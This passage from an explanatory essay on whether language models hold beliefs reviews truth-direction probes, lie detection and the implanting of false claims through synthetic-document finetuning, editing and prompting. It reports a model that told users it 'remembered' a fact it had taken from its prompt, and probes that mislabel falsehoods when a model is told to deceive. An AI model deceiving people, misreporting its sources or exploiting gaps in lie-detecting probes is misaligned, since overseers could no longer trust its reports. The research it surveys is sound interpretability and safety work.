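where m is the average for sentences of that kind, t is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one.

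A true affirmative sentence therefore lies at m + G + H, and a true negated one at m + G − H. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences has no way to separate G from H, so it measures distance along G + H. In that direction, a true negated sentence lies at a distance from its average proportional to

(G + H) · (G − H) = |G|² − |H|²,

where |G| and |H| are the lengths of the two directions. If they are equally long, the probe can't tell true negated sentences from false ones. If H is longer, it gets them backwards. This could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than guessing, although theirs were more complicated and they used a different model.

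Separating G from H solved the problem. Bürger and colleagues worked mainly with Meta's Llama 3 8B, training their method on some topics and testing it on others. If we pick one true and one false sentence at random, G gives the true one a higher score about 98 percent of the time. The same direction worked for German sentences and for sentences with "and" or "or", neither of which were in the training data. The researchers also found the two-direction pattern in models from Google and Mistral. In more realistic situations, the method detected models' lies with 94 percent accuracy.

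This is much better evidence of a truth representation than the probes of 2022 and 2023, because it meets the coherence and uniformity requirements fairly well. *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the procedure on a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and the general direction perfectly separated true from false sentences, whether or not they were negated.

### Do the newer probes generalise?

The success of Marks and Tegmark's probes on new topics doesn't come from the wording of the sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training a classifier on the words alone, with no access to the model. After training on sentences about which country a city is in, along with their negations, the classifier was right 50 percent of the time on sentences like "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'", the same as guessing. The published probes had scored 96 and 99 percent on two sizes of Llama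 2. In some other comparisons the wording did carry clues, but they favoured the wrong answers on the new topic. The probes' success could still come from some other property that the model computes, such as how widely people believe a claim.

Other recent papers found limits. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative facts at every layer. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on sentences of the same kind. Between the fourth and tenth layers, though, they misclassified almost all negated sentences, and they handled both kinds only in the middle of the network. Perhaps the early layers encode the association between Paris and France, and later ones take the "not" into account. Whatever the reason, a probe's accuracy on the kind of sentence it was trained on doesn't show whether it is at the right layer.

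*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) changed how true and false statements were presented, measured how unfamiliar the results were to the model, and argued that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. This would be a serious failure of coherence, since a belief about Paris shouldn't disappear because someone words it strangely. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) studied small models and found that a single direction captured less of the available information when the model couldn't produce many of the facts. This is less damaging to the case for beliefs, because we wouldn't expect a model to have beliefs about facts it never learned.

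Probes are least reliable when a model has reason to say something false, which is also when they would be most useful. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) traces this to how probes are trained. When a model is told to answer honestly, the true answer is also the answer it is supposed to give. A probe trained only in such situations can't separate the two, just as a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't separate G from H. If the model is then told to deceive, the probe may follow the answer the model is supposed to give and label a falsehood as true. A researcher could easily conclude that the model no longer represented the truth when it still did. The paper recommends training probes on both honest and deceptive situations.

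The same problem affects the model that agreed about Barcelona. If a probe trained on ordinary sentences began scoring "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" as true, the model might have come to believe the claim, or the probe might be responding to the answer the user wanted.

### False, unlikely and impossible

A representation of truth should classify both "Lyon is the capital of France" and "This figure is both a perfect square and a perfect circle" as false, even though only the first could have been true. A network that represented only how plausible a sentence is might treat them quite differently. We would also expect it to be wrong about surprising truths, such as that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) reports on research that compared the activations several open models, including GPT-2 and Llama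 3.2, produced for commonplace, improbable and impossible events. The university describes the result as evidence of a basic understanding of the real world.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, looked more closely at how Google's small Gemma 3 4B handles impossibility. The test used 17 philosophical cases, each with several wordings and a similar but coherent sentence for comparison. For example, the square that is also a circle was paired with "A square is drawn inside a circle." The model had to classify each sentence as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined. It called most of the sentences paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones.

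A probe separated the coherent sentences from the others with 79 percent accuracy at its best layer, averaged across the two groups, compared with 67 percent for the model's answers. Classifiers that used only the words or the length of the text reached at most 54 percent. So the network seems to detect that something is wrong with a sentence before it produces an answer, even if it then gives the wrong label.

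If models used separate directions for falsehood and impossibility, that would be evidence against a single representation of truth, since a probe for one might miss the other. Lee couldn't test this because the 85 sentences didn't include ordinary falsehoods like the one about Lyon. The coherent sentences were also all written as comparisons, so they may have differed from the rest in ways other than coherence. Lee concludes only that the activations contain information about coherence, and proposes editing them as the next step to see whether the model uses it.

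### If a probe met every requirement

The evidence for accuracy and for coherence under negation is strong, at least for simple factual sentences. The evidence for uniformity is mixed, and the evidence for use comes mostly from tasks in which the model has to say whether something is true. If later work found a direction that met all four requirements in a wide range of tasks, a representationalist would have most of what the theory requires. But Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately left several questions out of their requirements.

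These experiments don't test whether a model's states are about anything. Searle could accept every result and still say that the network was sorting symbols into two groups, which people call "true" and "false". To him, the edits would show that the groups affect the output, as the rule book does in the Chinese room. Someone who thinks that a state gets its meaning from its causes and effects would see the same results as much stronger evidence that the model's states have meaning.

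The requirements also don't specify whose belief the representation would be, and Alice's case shows how easily a probe can pick up the views of someone who is only described in the model's input. The requirements don't cover how beliefs should change over time either. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation, but they leave this open until researchers can measure it better.

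A dispositionalist would treat the representation as good evidence of how the model is likely to behave, but not as the belief itself. Failing to find such a representation would not rule out belief either. An interpretationist could attribute beliefs to a model that kept track of the truth in many different ways, as long as its behaviour made sense.

False beliefs pose a further difficulty. A probe for belief should score a falsehood as true if the model believes it. But researchers train and test these probes on sentences that are actually true or false, and assume the model is right about them. When a probe scores a falsehood as true, they usually can't tell whether the probe is wrong or the model believes the falsehood. To find out, they would need a falsehood they had good independent reason to think the model believed.

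## Implanting a false claim and testing whether the model believes it

Researchers can implant a false claim in a model by training the model on it. They choose a claim the model would normally reject, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C), and train the model until it gives the wrong temperature. Then they test it on tasks the training didn't cover. A model that has only learned to repeat the claim will give 450°F when asked about cakes, but will write recipes and plan bakeries as it did before. If the model believes the claim, its recipes and plans should change too.

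The researchers also know how the model answered before the training, so they can tell which changes the new claim caused. Ordinary text about baking contradicts the claim, so a recipe that uses 450°F is unlikely to come from anything else in the model's training data.

### What should follow from a new belief

Before marking the model's answers, researchers have to decide what a rational believer would conclude from the new claim. In model editing, which means changing what a trained model answers to a particular question, they usually check that related answers change too and that unrelated ones stay the same. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that working out what a rational believer would conclude is harder than it looks. Philosophers have studied the same problem in people, which they call belief revision, for decades without agreeing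 on a solution.

Suppose a model learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Perhaps both are American, or both Canadian. If the model treated their nationalities as independent, the odds between these options should now be

[P(Obama American) × P(Trudeau American)] / [P(Obama Canadian) × P(Trudeau Canadian)].

The model was almost certain that Obama is American and Trudeau Canadian, so those two terms are close to 1 and cancel out. If, to invent some numbers, it gave Trudeau a 0.0002 chance of being American and Obama a 0.0001 chance of being Canadian, it should now consider it twice as likely that both are American as that both are Canadian. The right answer depends on two tiny credences that nobody has measured. Hase and colleagues conclude that we can't judge how a model responds to new information without knowing its background beliefs.

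The implications of an absurd claim are even harder to work out. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Typical training examples, such as "The Space Needle is in London", also leave out who made the claim and on what evidence, which people consider when they decide which other beliefs to change.

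Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from a database of facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to provide known right answers. They then edited new facts into the language model and gave the same facts to the Bayesian model. The language model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the Bayesian model's, so the edits had left it with inconsistent answers.

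### Four kinds of claim and three methods

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, reduce this problem by describing, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true. For a false law of gravity, for example, the description can settle whether the Earth's year is still the same length. They implanted 24 claims, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The claims fall into four classes:

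| Class | Example | Relation to what the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Syria's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data contradicts it |
| Before the training data ends | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Contradicts news reports, but could easily have happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but conflicts with technical knowledge |
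| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Conflicts with basic knowledge |

The cake claim is in the egregious class, partly because the full version also recommends frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

The simplest way to implant a claim is prompting, which doesn't change the model's weights. Anthropic's Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions a model reads before a conversation starts), and the researchers used the one that most often made the model being tested accept the claim.

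Direct editing changes the weights where the network seems to store a fact. The researchers split each description into single sentences and turned these into replacements, such as changing the best temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F. An algorithm called AlphaEdit locates the layer that holds the old fact. It changes that layer's weights so that the activations for the subject lead to the new answer, while minimizing its effect on how the layer processes a large sample of Wikipedia text.

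Synthetic document finetuning is further training on generated documents that all treat the claim as true. A language model lists kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, then writes and revises them. The researchers used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, much as in its original training. Each generated document began with a tag that the model wasn't trained to predict. Without the web pages and the tag, the trained model tended to bring up the claim where it wasn't relevant.

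### Does the claim spread?

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge the model acquired in ordinary training. They measure it by the claim's generality, robustness and internal representation.

The tests of generality use tasks that the claim should affect only indirectly. For the cake claim, these included writing code for a smart oven, building a web page with a sample recipe, and describing the temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery. Another was estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot they run their ovens. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

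Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use the implanted claims in tasks like these, but direct editing mostly didn't. Models generally didn't use egregious claims in the practical tasks, though the false law of gravity did affect one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

One of the subtle claims was that a fictional Dr Elena Marconi had discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked each model whether a master's degree in finance should require psychology courses. The model trained on synthetic documents and the prompted model both recommended the courses and cited Marconi's research. The directly edited model gave general arguments for both sides and did not mention the claim.

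A further experiment shows that a model can learn to repeat a claim without using it much elsewhere. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how varied they were. When all the documents were paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions as it did after training on varied documents. It did much worse on the tests of generality, a difference that direct questions alone would not have revealed.

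### Does it survive a challenge?

Prompting nearly matched synthetic documents on generality, but not on robustness. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The prompted model correctly said that Kansas voters had rejected the constitutional amendment, while the model trained on synthetic documents still said that it had passed by 52 to 48 percent. The results were the same when the researchers showed each model a text containing the false claim and asked what was wrong with it.

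In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The prompted model apologised and admitted that its account had problems, while the model trained on synthetic documents defended the claim with details from them. The 24 claims generally survived such challenges only when implanted with synthetic documents, and even then the egregious ones often didn't.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the trained model was only pretending to believe the claim. They told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It was much less likely to stick to the claim there than a model trained on synthetic documents, at least for subtle claims and those about past events. They also trained a model on conversations in which they told it that the claim was false and that it had to pretend otherwise. Once they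 removed this instruction, the model no longer affirmed the claim. So training a model on the documents has different effects from getting it to pretend.

These challenges contain little evidence, so the researchers also supplied some. When a web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the trained models became much less likely to affirm the false claim. But the original model was also easily persuaded of most kinds of false claim when the search results supported them. The models seem to give great weight to whatever they have just read, so giving up a claim after a search doesn't show that it was only shallowly implanted.

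Reasoning for longer made little difference to whether the model kept the false claims. The researchers implanted six claims in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it mostly repeated itself. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes, but its answer was still the implanted 450°F. It switched between the false claim and the truth in at most 10 percent of its chains of reasoning. The researchers suggest that current training doesn't teach models to question deeply held beliefs. If so, a model trained to question them might abandon more of the claims.

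### Two tests with probes

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe scored the false version ("450°F") as true and the true version ("350°F") as false. Prompting and synthetic documents usually achieved this, except for the most egregious claims.

Here a probe scores falsehoods as true, and the model's behaviour is independent evidence that it believes them. But the probe gave similar results for prompted models, which often dropped their claims when challenged. Perhaps it detects what a model is temporarily treating as true, or the answer the prompt calls for. When the researchers told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the probe's scores for the implanted claims fell more in the prompted models than in the others.

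In a second, stricter test, the researchers used synthetic documents to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the implanted falsehoods as false, and tested it on the remaining topic. If the probe succeeded, something in the network would still distinguish the implanted falsehoods from truths.

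The probe did identify most of them. It failed on all the claims about events after the training data ends, and on three of the five about earlier events. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of Syria's government. The original model already treated the false versions, in which these events didn't happen, as likely.

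A successful probe also doesn't show that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe might be detecting traces of the training documents. The implanted true claims are there to rule this out, since a probe that only recognised recently learned material would misclassify them. But when the researchers broke a probe of this kind down into simpler features, some responded to hypothetical situations and others to how normal something is. The generated documents also used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did. If, as seems likely, the documents about true claims used such words less often, the probe could still have relied on this difference. That wouldn't show disbelief, since a person can believe a fact and also remember that it surprised her.

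### The false law of gravity

Whether a claim took hold depended heavily on how plausible it already was. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted success fairly well (R² was near 0.6 on most measures). Plausible claims usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while for egregious claims, adding more documents continued to help.

A likely reason is that an egregious claim conflicts with much more of what the model has learned. Under the real law of gravity, the force between two bodies is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. It follows that the time a planet takes to complete a circular orbit is proportional to r^1.5. If the force were proportional to 1/r³, the time would be proportional to r². Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last

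5.2^1.5 ≈ 11.9 Earth years under the real law,

5.2² ≈ 27 Earth years under the false one.

The training text gives the length of Jupiter's year as about 12 Earth years in many places, which conflicts with the implanted claim, and the same kind of conflict arises for every other planet and satellite. The researchers' description could account for some of these conflicts, but 40,000 documents can't revise all of astronomy to fit the claim. By comparison, little else in the training text depends on how Kansas voted.

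The model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues report this without explaining it. The training may have added the new law without removing the old one, so that different requests bring out different laws. A physics problem requires a formula, and the documents repeated the new one many times. A request to find a mistake directs the model to whatever conflicts with the rest of its knowledge, and the new law conflicts with much of it. The same request usually failed to make a model reject the Kansas claim, perhaps because that claim conflicted with less of what the model knew.

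This resembles David Lewis's fragmented beliefs about Nassau Street, and a dispositionalist would count the model as an in-between case. The model could also have learned to use the formula without accepting it, like a student who has been told to use it in an exam. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could ask the model to plan a satellite's orbit without mentioning either formula in the prompt.

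### Claims tied to a prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They put a claim between the tags, followed it with a document that assumed the claim was true, and trained the model to predict the document. They repeated this for up to 10,000 claims, then tested the model on new ones.

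An answer counted as a success only if it relied on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B succeeded 9 percent of the time before training, 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000. When a prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model wrote that it remembered this and calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023. The date came from the prompt, so a model's own account of where it got a claim is poor evidence of the actual source.

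The trained model did nearly as well as one trained with ordinary synthetic document finetuning on questions about a claim's consequences, but it gave up claims more easily when a user insisted that reliable sources contradicted them. In a larger Qwen model, about 90 percent of answers followed the claim after training, but at most 20 percent followed it without citing the prompt, so the model was mostly following the prompt.

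Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside Qwen3-8B. They used a method that translates activations in the middle of the network into the words those activations make more likely, and counted how many of the top ten were words like "false" and "wrong". Just after the model read a false claim between the tags, the average count was 0.534 before training and 0.013 afterwards, close to the 0.010 for true claims.

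This might mean the model had come to accept the claims, but training could also have suppressed the reaction itself. When the researchers put false statements in the prompt without the tags, the count fell from 1.74 before training to between 0.31 and 0.34 afterwards, even though the model had not been told to accept these statements. The count predicted which claims the model would defend against a user's objections only after a further stage of training.

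In that further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for using claims without mentioning the prompt. Its scores rose, but they acknowledge that it may only have learned to leave out the source. They use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes.

### Does resembling knowledge amount to believing?

Belief depth measures how closely an implanted claim resembles what a model learned in ordinary training. Suppose the claim about Kansas behaves just like the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If the model believes the fact about Paris, it presumably believes the claim about Kansas too. But if it has no beliefs, the experiment has only produced another state like the one it has for Paris. The comparison therefore can't settle whether models have beliefs.

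The individual tests are still evidence, because they don't all depend on that comparison. Schwitzgebel's belief* requires a model to use a claim in a new task and draw conclusions from it, whatever else the model knows. Robustness is harder to interpret, because determined users have talked models out of even elementary facts. A claim that the model gives up after a few challenges may be no less robust than some of its ordinary knowledge.

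Implanting falsehoods also rules out the explanation that the probes respond only to what is true. The probes could still be responding to what the training text often repeats, because the 40,000 documents make the implanted claim very common in that text.

The least belief-like part of the results is how the model acquired the claims. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice made the model less likely to adopt only the egregious claims. When asked, the model could easily identify such documents as untrustworthy, but it still learned from them. Citing real institutions rather than invented ones also made no difference. Hase and colleagues complain that edits give a model no information about where a claim comes from, but here the documents included that information and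 it mostly had no effect.

The training also changed models' answers about unrelated subjects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various invented things were real, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave an average probability of 0.008 that they were real. After ordinary synthetic document finetuning on a single false claim about something else, the average rose to 0.343.

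People also come to believe things they have heard many times from poor sources, so an irrational origin doesn't show that a state isn't a belief. Representationalists can easily accept this, because on their theory whether a state is a belief depends on what it does now. Interpretationists who follow Lewis will find it harder to accept, because they assign a subject the beliefs it ought to have given its evidence. A reader who had seen 40,000 documents, each with a notice saying that it was false, ought not to have believed them.
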